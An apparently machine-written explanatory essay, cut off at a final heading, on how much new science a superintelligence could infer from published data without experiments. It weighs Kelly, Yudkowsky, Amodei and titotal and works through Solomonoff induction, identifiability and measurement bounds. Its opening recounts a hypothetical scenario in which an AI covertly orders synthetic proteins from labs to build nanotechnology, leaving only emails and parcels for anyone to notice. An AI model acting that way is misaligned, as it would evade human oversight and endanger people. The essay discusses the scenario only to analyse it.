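# How much new science a superintelligence could infer from existing data and literature

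## The question and the four premises behind a yes

Writers on AI risk use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that reasons much better than the best humans in every field but has finite computing power. They disagree about how much new science such a system could work out from the published record alone, meaning the papers, datasets and archived observations that an AI system could read today. Some discoveries have come from old measurements. Johannes Kepler, for example, used observations that Tycho Brahe had made years earlier to work out that Mars's orbit is an ellipse. Many other discoveries have come from measuring things that nobody had measured before.

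The answer affects how fast a radical technology could arrive and whether anyone would notice it beforehand. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attacked one well-known scenario in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his site The Technium. In the scenario, a new AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, learns to design artificial proteins in a few hours more, and emails rush orders to a dozen online laboratories. The parcels arrive two days later, and the proteins in them, once mixed, assemble into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Nobody runs an experiment, and the only physical traces are some emails and parcels. If the design needed testing at each stage, the AI would also need laboratory space, equipment, people or robots to operate it, and months to work through failed batches. An outsider could notice any of that. Hopes for medicine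 also depend on the answer. If a cure for some cancer already follows from published papers, a good enough reader could find it without new experiments.

### No experiments, a few, or fewer

People who argue about this often conflate three claims. The strongest is that a superintelligence would need no new experiments and would produce a working design just by reading and thinking. A weaker claim is that it would need a few experiments, perhaps several measurements and one failed prototype. The weakest is that it would need fewer experiments than humans would.

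Needing fewer experiments is very different from needing almost none. Suppose human chemists would need ten thousand assays (laboratory tests of what a compound does) to find a certain drug. A system that found it with a thousand would strongly support the claim of fewer experiments, but it would still keep a laboratory busy for months. Finding the drug with five assays would be a different kind of achievement, and finding it with none would be different again. So the large body of evidence that clever planning saves experiments does little to show that cleverness could replace them. Hardly anyone denies the claim of fewer experiments. Kelly himself has "no doubt" that a super AI could accelerate science.

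### Counting evidence in bits

The thought that a little data might go a very long way starts from some simple arithmetic. A prior is the probability that someone gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence in question. Bayes's rule gives the revision:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ its probability if the hypothesis is false)

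Suppose a biochemist thinks an enzyme has a one in five chance of surviving at 60 °C, or odds of 1 to 4. She then finds an old paper in which the enzyme happened to go through a purification step that heat-stable enzymes survive eight times as often as others do, and it survived. Her odds become 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, and the probability rises from 20% to 67%. A bit of evidence doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another, so the paper gave her three bits without her doing a new experiment.

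About thirty observations are enough to identify the one true hypothesis among a billion equally likely ones if each observation rules out half of those that remain, since 2³⁰ is roughly 1.07 billion. Each such observation provides one bit of evidence and doubles the probability of every remaining hypothesis. If the observations only favour hypotheses and never exclude any, thirty bits bring the true one to about even odds against all the others combined, and ten more bring it to a thousand to one. Four letters of plain text take up about thirty bits in a computer, and the published record is many billions of times larger.

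But an observation helps only if it bears on the question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk and the best-known defender of the view that little data suffices, accepts this in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with a moral about inference. He writes that we can't expect one more bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit uncorrelated with some quantity carries no information about it. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal made a similar point about cameras in a 2023 reply to the story. In a pitch-black room with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera records hardly more information than a Game Boy's camera.

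In practice, the uncertainty is often about parameters, the numbers in a theory or model that someone has to measure or derive, such as the rate of a particular reaction. A model with a hundred unknown parameters, each with ten possible values, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible settings. Identifying the right one takes about 332 bits, which is still a trivial amount of text. But if nobody has recorded anything that depends on one of those reaction rates, the published record contains zero bits about that rate, however many terabytes it contains about other things.

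### The four premises

Set out in steps, the case for designing a technology without experiments needs these premises:

1. Scientists already know the laws that govern the technology, or recorded observations fix them.
2. The published record contains the particular facts that the design depends on, or those facts follow from what it contains.
3. The system can compute the consequences of the laws and facts with the resources available to it.
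4. A design derived in this way works when someone builds it, with few or no trials.

Premise 1 looks strong for ordinary matter at ordinary energies, since the quantum mechanics of electrons and nuclei is about a century old. Where the premise fails, the remedy tends to be a large instrument. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of particle physics in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Theorists there have devised a wide range of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent theorists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

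Premise 2 concerns what the laws of physics leave open. A commenter under *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a 2026 post by RobertM on the forum LessWrong, asked what it could mean to need an experiment when those laws fit on a postcard. On this view, once experiments have established the laws, further experiments only save computation. Others in the thread answered that the laws describe how things develop but not where they start, so an AI with enough computing power to derive biology from physics would still have to know what a dog is. This seems right, because quantum mechanics permits an enormous number of genomes, and only evolution's actual history determines which of them exist. How much of that history is already in databases is a separate question. One participant was sure that an AI would still have data to collect, but warned against using human needs to estimate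 how much.

The remark about saving computation also raises a problem for premise 3. Laws that are short to write down can be impractical to calculate with. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Storing the electrons' exact joint quantum state on a coarse grid, with ten points along each axis, takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore approximate, and they learn which approximations to trust by comparing them with measurements. When a calculation requires too much computation, making the substance and measuring it may be the most practical way to get the answer.

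Premise 4 is listed separately from premise 2, even though both can involve missing facts, because designers often don't know which facts they lack until something breaks. An engineer can have the right laws, good data and a sound calculation, and the part can still crack because the supplier's steel contains a trace impurity.

The claim that a superintelligence could design a technology with no experiments is true only if all four premises hold for every component of the design. The claim that it would need only a few experiments can still be true if the premises have gaps, provided that the gaps are small and the system can tell where they are. The claim that it would need fewer experiments than a human team doesn't depend on any of the four, because a system with the wrong theory, patchy data and too little computing power could still learn more from each test than the team would. The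 premises can also hold for one technology and fail for another, so a general verdict on them would not mean much. For example, designing a new bridge and designing a drug against ageing draw on very different recorded facts.

### Where the main writers stand

Yudkowsky has a reputation for claiming that a superintelligence would need no experiments, and his fiction partly justifies it. In *That Alien Message*, humans living inside an alien computer simulation read a handful of alien physics papers and learn far more from the experiments in them than the aliens had. They do their engineering in simulation, have an unsuspecting alien mix some vials that arrive by mail, and get working nanomachines. All this takes three alien days but half a billion years of human thought, so the story relies on a very strong form of premise 3.

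Yudkowsky makes a weaker claim in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. In the section *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they concede that even incredibly intelligent reasoners must "occasionally" wait for results. They compare research to a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which are spent on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, most of it now spent in the shop. They argue that thought can shorten the hour in the shop too, and list six ways.

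Two of the six methods remove the need for a test. A reasoner may realise that earlier observations already contain the answer; Yudkowsky and Soares point to AIs that learn to pilot robots, sometimes purely in simulation. Or the reasoner may take its ten best guesses and build a device that works whichever of them is true. The other four methods still use experiments but get results faster. The reasoner might find a faster test that is about as reliable, or run many quick and unreliable tests in parallel. It might run several complicated tests at once and untangle the muddled data by thinking. Or it might build something that experiments faster, such as a single bacterium with the genes to make every drug of interest, which would replace a long series of orders to a laboratory.

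Most of the list supports the claim that a superintelligence would need fewer experiments, and the two exceptions depend on the premises. A robot simulator is useful because its makers put in realistic masses and friction, which is premise 2. A device built for ten possibilities fails if the truth is an eleventh. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as a case of intelligent people reducing a bottleneck. It was planned to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, and it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. But the project was a huge measurement effort. Better methods let researchers read DNA faster, but they still had to measure the sequence because nobody could deduce it.

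Einstein is a better example for Yudkowsky and Soares. General relativity explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had already recorded, and they argue that careful thinkers could therefore have accepted the theory before the eclipse observations of 1919. (They say that test came eight years later, which is right only if one counts from Einstein's preliminary prediction of 1911; he finished the theory in November 1915.) This is the most favourable kind of case for premise 1, because a single law covers every falling or orbiting body, and it is little guide to reaction rates or genomes.

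Amodei also claims that fewer experiments would be needed, but he thinks there is a minimum. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical law. He imagines a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He guesses that it would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could deliver a century's progress in one year, because experiments take time and researchers must repeat them some "irreducible" number of times to learn what no one can deduce. He told Ross Douthat that at some level "you just have to try things," in an interview quoted by a commenter on *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*.

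Amodei does think that biologists have missed conclusions they could have drawn from what they already knew. They had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but by his count it took another 25 years for people to realise they could repurpose it to edit genes. He suspects that scientists who were better at connecting existing knowledge could make hundreds of comparable discoveries. Even so, the AI he describes is a virtual biologist that designs and runs experiments, and he says explicitly that he does not mean a tool for analysing data.

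A reply in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* questions the floor. The commenter does not see how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks would be unavoidable even with many times more intellectual labour than civilisation has yet spent on any topic. This is a fair objection to that confidence, but it gives no reason to think that the floor is zero.

titotal rejects the claim of no experiments and grants a good deal of the rest. Given the same information, titotal writes, an AI could have found the laws of physics "way, way faster" than humans did, but it could not have done so without the experiments. Observations must be fit for the purpose. Someone has to isolate the variable, measure at the right scale, and often build equipment for that one job, and a webcam pointed at a falling apple does none of this. titotal adds that a real AI would have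 far more than a webcam to go on.

Kelly objects most strongly. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that one can solve problems by thinking about them smartly enough. He holds that no intelligence could find out how the human body works by reading all the scientific literature and contemplating it, or get from past fission experiments to working fusion in a day. He argues that the data do not exist yet, and that experiments on living things take calendar time because cells metabolise at their own pace. The second reason matters only if the data really are missing, so his argument depends on the first, which he asserts confidently without listing what is missing. He may well be right about the data, but that depends on what the existing record contains in each field.

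Some of the remaining disagreement arises because people are imagining different reasoners. In *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, RobertM complains that Amodei's millions of geniuses fall well short of a superintelligence, a mind so far beyond human that it gets around what looked like fundamental bottlenecks. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) consider a mind with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, constrained only by physical law, and point out that any limit on such a mind also limits everything less intelligent. But a proof that an unlimited reasoner could extract some law from a dataset would not show that a finite one could.

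## Ideal reasoners and the falling apple

An ideal reasoner is an imagined mind that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express, updates perfectly on the evidence, and has unlimited computing power. Nobody could build one, but it sets an upper limit on what a superintelligence could learn from the same observations. Yudkowsky used this limit in *That Alien Message* to argue that human scientists waste almost all the evidence they collect. People have since argued at length over one sentence in the story, about a webcam and a falling apple.

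### The message in the stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on today's scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars all over the galaxy begin to change, one per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The light from these changes is synchronized only at Earth, so most people think it is a message in bits. The bits fall into groups of 32, each consisting of four 8-bit numbers, and after about five hours the sequence starts roughly repeating at the 16,385th bit. People therefore lay it out as a grid with 512 groups to a row. When the stars stop changing about seven weeks later, the grid has 256 rows and contains 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte.

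After years of analysis, two theories survive. One treats the grid as a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a cellular automaton, an array of cells that all update by one fixed rule. To guard against theories that only fit noise, researchers occasionally show the first 32 rows to brilliant students who have never seen the data and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. The students reinvent both theories but don't improve on them.

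A second grid arrives ten years after the first. Its first 128 bits rule out the leading automaton theories and are consistent with small movements of the objects in the five-dimensional space. Physicists write down equations of motion. The third grid, after another ten years, is the first to contain information about accelerations, and it forces a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as the physicists expect. All seven grids together total less than four megabytes.

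Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein did not come "within a million light-years" of using sensory data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would, by the third frame of a falling apple, have invented general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps not the dominant one compared with Newtonian mechanics. He does not claim that three frames would establish the theory. He adds that the superintelligence might even guess it from the first frame, if that frame showed the statics of a bent blade of grass.

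The story illustrates this view but is not evidence for it, because Yudkowsky decided what his scientists would find. The scientists also start with a great deal of knowledge. A commenter under the story objected that Einstein could think as he did because the world had been bombarding him with data since birth, and that a mind with nothing but one frame per decade would go mad. Yudkowsky answers within the story that mathematicians would have invented vector spaces, projections and calculus even if they had never seen a billiard ball accelerate. That is plausible for the mathematics, but far more laws are mathematically possible than hold in any one universe. Even in the story, after millennia of frames, the scientists don't fully know the aliens' physics.

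### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky measures his fictional scientists against Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It gives every string of bits x a probability, which *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) writes in this form:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length in bits of program p on a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program. A ten-bit program adds 1/1,024 to the sum and an eleven-bit program adds half as much, so short programs contribute the most. The predicted probability that a given bit comes next after x is M(x followed by that bit) divided by M(x).

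Suppose only two programs have reproduced the data so far. One is 20 bits long and prints a 1 next, and the other is 23 bits long and prints a 0 next. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight, so the method gives a 1 a probability of 8/9. If a 0 appears, the method discards the shorter program permanently. This is Bayes's rule with a prior that halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit needed to write it down.

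Fourteen years later Solomonoff proved how quickly these predictions improve, as *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* recounts. Assume that some computable process generates the bits, possibly with an element of chance, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for that process. At each step, take the gap between the probability the method gives to a 1 and the true probability, and square it. The expected total over an endless stream satisfies

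Σ E[(predicted probability − true probability)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K ≈ 0.35 K

The proof relies on the true process being one of the hypotheses, with a starting weight of about 2^(−K). The weighted mixture therefore always gives the data at least that fraction of the probability the true process gives them, however badly the other hypotheses do. Sterkenburg (2026) uses this in *Solomonoff induction* to show that a mixture can never fall more than a fixed number of bits behind any one of its members. Here the limit is K bits, or K ln 2 in natural-logarithm units. A gap of d between the predicted and true probabilities uses up at least 2d² of that limit, which is where the factor ln 2 / 2 comes from.

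If K is 10,000 bits, about the size of a 1,250-character paragraph, the total squared error can't exceed 3,466. Giving 50% to a bit that is certain adds a squared error of 0.25, so a predictor can do this at most about 13,900 times, ever. The stars in the story send that many bits in under four hours. An error of ten percentage points adds only 0.01, so the predictor can make about 347,000 of those. For a process without chance, *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a related limit of K ln 2, or 6,931 for the same K, on the sum of the probabilities assigned to wrong bits.

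This supports Yudkowsky's argument, because the evidence an ideal reasoner needs grows with the length of the shortest program that describes the process, and the laws of physics can be written as a short program.

### What the bound leaves out

No computer can run Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg explains why with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence by running that predictor and always choosing a next bit to which it assigns a probability of 50% or less. The predictor never learns this sequence, so every computable predictor fails on some computable pattern. Programmers can approximate Solomonoff induction ever more closely by running more programs for longer, but in general they can't tell how close they are. Yudkowsky would bet that not even a superintelligence will come remotely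 close to using its sensory information efficiently, though he says he doesn't trust his ability to set such limits.

K also depends on the choice of universal computer. *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes that any two choices give probabilities within constant factors of each other, which is why theorists usually treat the choice as insignificant. That is reasonable for an endless stream of data, but over three frames the constant could decide which theory ranks first. General relativity has a short program in a language with curved spacetime built in, as Newton's theory does in a language with his law built in. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites an extreme result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that any behaviour in any environment counts as optimal under some choice of universal computer.

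The bound covers only further predictions of the same stream. This is a more serious gap for anyone who wants to invent technology, because predicting how a new device will behave means predicting a stream that nobody has recorded. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that a reasoner can predict well without ever identifying the true process. After a thousand falling apples, a predictor that used only the rule that things accelerate downwards at a constant rate would make hardly any mistakes, but that rule wouldn't give it the orbit of Mercury. The bound also doesn't determine when the errors occur. If someone turned the webcam towards the sky after a year of apples, the predictor could make its remaining mistakes then.

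Finally, K has to cover much more than the laws. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gives the example of a string made by writing the whole numbers in binary one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. A tiny program can print this string, which contains every possible finite message, including a complete description of our universe. But using it to predict anything requires knowing where to look, and specifying the place takes as many bits as the description itself. Hutter therefore requires a theory to include the observer's location. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) summarises his rule as minimising the length of the theory plus the length of the instructions for finding the observer in it.

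For the webcam, those instructions would have to describe the lens, the colour encoding, the lighting and the apple. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, the LessWrong discussion of titotal's reply to the story, one commenter recalls Yudkowsky estimating that the laws of physics take about 500 bits to describe. Another guesses that a megabyte might be enough to connect the laws to what the camera records. On those figures, the laws would make up one part in 16,000 of the description. The allowance for squared error would rise from 3,466 to about 2.8 million, nearly all of it for learning about apples and cameras.

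### titotal's reply

titotal reads the sentence about the apple as a claim about probability. On this reading, three frames would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the superintelligence's ranking, and one frame of an apple plus one of grass would give general relativity a decently high likelihood. That is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote. titotal acknowledges another reading, on which the AI merely invents the equations while playing with mathematics, and sets it aside. A monkey at a typewriter could produce the equations of gravity without having deduced them, and what matters to titotal is whether the AI could use the frames to achieve anything.

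titotal is generous about the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two of them, points near the middle of the red patch move further than points near its rim. Some markings vanish at one edge and new ones appear at the other. An AI could infer from this that the patch is a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame could show that motion changes over time. After that the returns fall quickly, because a twenty-first frame of the same fall contains almost nothing that was not in the first twenty.

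Suppose the camera films two apples falling side by side. They speed up at the same rate and don't approach each other. To someone who has never heard of the Earth, this is evidence against the idea that masses attract. The apples do attract each other, but far too weakly to see. For two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart, Newton's formula gives a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, so each apple accelerates at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². titotal's figure is 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s², because titotal did not divide the force by the mass. The same error affects two more numbers in the post. Alone in empty space, the apples would collide after about thirty hours, where titotal gives five days. In the first ten seconds each would move about 13 ångströms, where titotal gives one.

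The correction doesn't change the conclusion. If one pixel covers a millimetre, 13 ångströms is about a millionth of a pixel. A gentle breeze, which titotal puts at 0.02 newtons on an apple, exerts more than seven billion times the force of the other apple's gravity. Averaging over many videos might not help, because the apples could disturb the air in a way that always nudges them together. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in a laboratory, but titotal notes that he needed a 160 kg ball, a torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

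The downward acceleration has too many possible causes. The camera could be aboard a spaceship with its engines on. The ground could push or pull everything with a constant force, or objects could simply accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's explanation needs an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, and titotal thinks Ockham's razor would count heavily against it. Even an AI that settled on attraction could not tell whether the force falls off with the square or the cube of the distance.

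General relativity is further out of reach, because the evidence for preferring it to Newton's theory came from precise astronomical measurements of effects that would not show up in a video of an apple. Silver (2026) explains in *Beyond Popular Science* that astronomers had found that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newtonian mechanics allows. titotal gives the excess as 38 arcseconds a century, which was Urbain Le Verrier's 1859 estimate. The modern value is 43, or about a hundredth of a degree. The other classic test was the bending of starlight by 1.75 arcseconds at the edge of the sun.

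titotal's last argument is a trick on the reader. The post opens with two pictures, an apple and some grass, and invites readers to think how a superintelligence might get general relativity out of them. Both turn out to be computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An AI that found general relativity in these pictures would have been wrong about what produced them. An AI that sees only images can't rule out that it is in such a world, and titotal argues that the makers of a simulated room would put in only the simplest laws that served their purpose.

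### The defenders' answers

The most effective defender in the LessWrong discussion questions titotal's idea of simplicity. Newton's theory predicts an inverse-square force, and general relativity predicts very nearly the same one, so observing that force would favour neither. Newton's theory is preferred only if one treats it as the default. titotal answers that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols, and that anyone simulating an apple in a room would skip both theories and write F = mg. The defender replies that this confuses the length of a description with the time it takes to run. Physicists consider the theory of the strong nuclear force elegant because its equation is short, though nobody knows how to solve it numerically in every case. Einstein's field equations also fit on one line, at least for a reader who knows the geometry of curved spaces as well as Euclid's.

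The defender is right about the measure, since Solomonoff's weights depend only on length. This also weakens titotal's complaint about the unseen planet. Specifying a number as large as 10²⁵ takes at most 84 bits, and usually far fewer, so an enormous mass off-screen adds little to the length of a hypothesis. But it does add some, and the apple's fall never provides enough evidence to offset it. If Newton's gravity plus a planet took 40 bits more to describe than constant acceleration, an ideal reasoner that had seen only the apple fall would favor constant acceleration by about a trillion to one.

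titotal gives some ground too, and agrees that general relativity may have been the simplest explanation for someone who knew what Einstein knew about electromagnetism and the speed of light. The same defender declines to defend the three-frame claim at all, saying that it may or may not be an overstatement and that nothing important depends on it.

Other defenders say that titotal considers too little of the evidence. They argue that apples and grass depend on chemistry, which a purely Newtonian world could not support, so the presence of an apple favours quantum mechanics and relativity. A commenter under *That Alien Message* had made a similar argument about a video of a falling rock, citing the density of the air, the spectrum of the light and the structure of the camera. titotal replies convincingly that an AI can't rebuild the spectrum from a webcam's video if it doesn't know the frequencies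 of the camera's filters. The webcam records only three numbers per pixel, each the total light that gets through one filter. On chemistry, titotal points again to the computer-generated apple, which required no chemistry.

That last reply is weaker than it looks. As another commenter observes, somebody made the picture, and an ideal reasoner could ask which universes contain beings who would make pictures of apples. Yudkowsky describes the theoretical limit similarly. A reasoner with infinite computing power searches all universes with simple physics for those that contain an Earth where some process makes the stars flicker in the observed order. An ideal reasoner might therefore learn a lot about physics from a drawing of an apple, but it would do so by simulating universes until it found apples in them, which no finite system could do. This defence works only if we drop premise 3, which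 requires that the system can do the computation with the resources it has.

### Which reading survives

Yudkowsky's sentence, taken literally, is hard to refute because it claims so little. An ideal reasoner gives every computable hypothesis some weight from the start, so it is already considering general relativity before it sees the first frame. A finite superintelligence has to think of the theory first, and it may well do so. Yudkowsky points out that Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry decades before Einstein used it. Seeing the apple contributes little in either case. Whether a finite system considers the theory depends mostly on how much mathematics it has explored.

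The claim that titotal attacks is false for any finite system. Near the Earth's surface, Newton's and Einstein's predictions for a falling apple differ by roughly one part in a billion, so three frames would barely change the odds between the two theories. No number of additional frames of the same kind would change that.

Having the right theory on a list of candidates is still useful, because a reasoner that has both Newtonian gravity and general relativity can work out where their predictions differ and look there. Mercury's orbit is one such place, and a superintelligence with access to the published record would find that the discrepancy of 43 arcseconds per century had already been measured. If it had only a webcam, it would know that it needed a telescope to make the measurement.

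## When data cannot settle which law is true

Statisticians would call the trouble with the apple videos an identifiability problem. A law or parameter is identifiable from a given kind of data if enough of that data would determine it. Modellers call a parameter structurally identifiable if unlimited, noise-free data of that kind would determine it, and practically identifiable if the data in hand determine it closely enough to be useful. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) notes that practical identifiability still has no universally accepted mathematical definition.

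### When only a product can be learned

Castro and de Boer (2020), in *Testing structural identifiability by a simple scaling method*, give a small example. A population x dies off at a rate that is the product of two parameters:

dx/dt = −λ₁λ₂x, so x(t) = x₀e^(−λ₁λ₂t)

Suppose x is the number of beetles, λ₁ is how many times a day each beetle meets a bird, and λ₂ is the chance that the bird eats it. A death rate of 0.1 per day could come from 0.5 meetings a day with a 20% chance of death, or from 0.2 meetings with a 50% chance. Both pairs give the same number of beetles at every moment, so even a perfect count would determine only the product λ₁λ₂. Castro and de Boer contrast this with a model in which beetles arrive at a rate λ₁ and die at a rate λ₂. There the count determines both parameters, because the population levels off at λ₁/λ₂, at a speed that depends only on λ₂.

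To separate the factors in the original model, someone has to measure something else, such as the number of meetings. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) makes the general point that extra data can't resolve such parameters while the measurement scheme stays the same. For modellers who can't run new experiments, *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) suggests taking some of the parameters from the literature instead. A system that had read everything would be very good at this. If one paper reports beetle counts and another reports how often birds catch the beetles they meet, the two papers together determine both parameters.

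The Moon's orbit and an apple's fall depend on the product of the gravitational constant G and the Earth's mass, not on either alone. Astronomers could have recorded orbits perfectly for another thousand years without learning the Earth's mass in kilograms. Cavendish could separate the two because he measured the pull of balls he had weighed. But Newton had already guessed, from the weight of surface rocks and material from mines, that the Earth was five or six times as dense as water. The modern figure is 5.5. A good guess based on other evidence can therefore sometimes stand in for a missing measurement.

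Yudkowsky's example of a bent blade of grass has the same problem. titotal points out that the picture doesn't show the grass's mass, its density, or the source of the force that keeps it upright. How far a uniform blade droops depends on its weight divided by its stiffness, so a limp blade in weak gravity can look exactly like a stiff one in strong gravity.

### A limit on every estimate

Fisher information measures how much a set of data can reveal about a parameter. For one measurement whose errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ,

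information = (change in the expected reading per unit change in the parameter)² ÷ σ²

Information from independent measurements adds up. The variance of any unbiased estimate (one that is right on average) is at least 1 divided by the total information, a limit called the Cramér–Rao bound.

A camera that locates a falling apple to within 1 mm can be used to measure g, the apple's acceleration. A fall of 1 m takes 0.45 seconds, and in that time the apple would fall about 0.10 m further if g were 1 m/s² larger. The Fisher information about g in one frame taken at the end of the fall is therefore about 0.10² ÷ 0.001², or 10,000, which can fix g to within about 0.01 m/s². A hundred such frames can fix it to within 0.001 m/s², and each further tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many frames.

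The restriction to unbiased estimates matters because someone who always answers 9.8 without looking at the data has zero variance. The van Trees inequality removes that restriction. As *Asymptotics in Quantum Statistics* states it, the average squared error is at least one divided by the sum of the expected information in the data and the information in the prior. *Analysis of the Bayesian Cramer-Rao lower bound in astrometry* (2016) applies this to finding the position of an object in the sky, where the bound covers every rule for turning data into an estimate. Even a superintelligence could not beat the bound with better statistics, though it could still lower the bound by bringing more prior knowledge or finding more informative data.

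When a model has several parameters, the information becomes a matrix. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the matrix's eigenvalues measure how much information there is about different combinations of parameters. For the beetles, one eigenvalue is zero, because doubling the number of meetings and halving the danger of each leaves the count unchanged.

### The apple as a calculation

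If gravity weakens with height, as Newton's theory predicts, an apple accelerates slightly more as it nears the ground. Detecting this would rule out the theory that gravity is simply a constant downward pull. For a fall of height h from rest, the apple goes further than constant acceleration would take it by

h² ÷ 3R = 1 ÷ (3 × 6,371,000) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸ m

where h is 1 m and R is the Earth's radius in metres. The camera's 1 mm error is about 19,000 times larger. Averaging n independent frames divides the error by √n, so it takes 19,000², or nearly 4 × 10⁸, frames to bring the error down to the size of the effect.

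That figure is a minimum, because it applies only if every frame catches the last instant of a fall and the observer already knows g and exactly how the apple started. Otherwise the observer must estimate g and the starting conditions from the same video, and small changes in those estimates imitate most of the effect. With frames spread evenly over the fall, the part of the effect that remains averages only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ m, and the number of frames needed rises to about 2.5 × 10¹¹. Recording them at 30 frames a second would take some 270 years of continuous falling, and the error would still be as large as the effect.

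The frames must also have independent errors. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, perhaps because the same lens distorts every frame, then averaging any number of frames gives no more precision than 1/ρ independent ones. With a correlation of one in a million, the whole archive would be no better than a million independent frames, far fewer than the calculation needs. Air resistance is a bigger problem. It shortens the fall of a 0.1 kg apple by roughly 3 mm, about 50,000 times the effect, and because both grow to a first approximation with the fourth power of time, the video can determine only the difference between them.

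General relativity changes the acceleration at the Earth's surface by about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its value, which changes the distance fallen by 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ m over a one-metre fall. But an observer has no independent value of g to compare this with. Someone who believed Newton would fit a value of g that differed by seven parts in ten billion from what Newton's formula gives for the Earth's mass and radius, and would see nothing wrong with the fit. The observer could detect relativity only from the change in the shape of the path, which is about 10⁻¹⁶ m, less than a tenth of the width of a proton. With measurement errors of 1 mm, that would take at least 10²⁶ frames.

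Even measurements from purpose-built instruments can fail to settle which law is true. *Comparison of 3 absolute gravimeters based on different methods* (2010) describes a gravimeter that drops a reflector 20 cm in a vacuum and tracks it with a laser. *Experimental assessment of the speed of light perturbation in free-fall absolute gravimeters* (2015) explains that such an instrument finds the reflector's position at each moment by counting and timing interference fringes in the laser light. In *On the effect of the light propagation within the corner-cube reflector* (2018), Nagornyi and Svitlov treat the rate at which gravity changes with height as already known rather than estimating it from these positions. If the model leaves that rate out, they write, the fitted g shifts by the rate multiplied by roughly a third of the length of the drop. For a 20 cm drop, this is about two parts in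 a hundred million.

*Relativistic Theory of the Falling Retroreflector Gravimeter* (2017) proposed a correction of seven parts in a billion for the time light spends inside the reflector, and data from real drops seemed to confirm it. Nagornyi and Svitlov argue that the correction comes from giving the model an absolute distance, although the instrument records only changes in distance. They say that fitting the faulty model to the data was bound to reproduce the same error. Their objection is persuasive, and it means that specialists with excellent data can mistake an error in their model for a physical effect.

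### Why high-energy laws hide

Physicists use effective field theory to work out how much an unknown law at high energies can affect events at low ones. Suppose undiscovered particles have a mass equivalent to an energy M, and an experiment runs at a much lower energy E. The particles mostly shift the values of parameters already in the low-energy theory, and the measured values include that shift, as they did with g. The remaining effects are usually smaller by a power of E/M, often the square.

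The weak nuclear force is an example. A particle called the W carries this force when a muon, a heavy relative of the electron, decays. The W has a mass of about 80 GeV (billion electronvolts), while the muon has a mass of only about 0.1 GeV. The muon's decay rate depends almost entirely on the strength of the W's interaction divided by the W's mass, so a heavier W that interacted proportionally more strongly would produce almost the same decays. The difference would be of the order of (0.1 ÷ 80)², or about two parts in a million.

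The suppression matters less when the low-energy theory forbids a process. Seeing a single proton decay in a large tank of water would be evidence of physics at energies far beyond the reach of any accelerator, because there would be no ordinary proton decays to confuse it with.

This makes it hard to infer the deepest laws from everyday observations, but it also makes those laws unimportant for most technology. Chemical reactions involve energies of around 10 electronvolts or less. A new particle at 10¹³ electronvolts, near the limit of today's largest accelerator, would typically alter them by about (10 ÷ 10¹³)², or one part in 10²⁴. A drug designer can ignore an effect that small. Premise 1, that scientists already know the relevant laws, is therefore strong for ordinary matter even though particle physics is unfinished.

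### Loose parameters and sharp predictions

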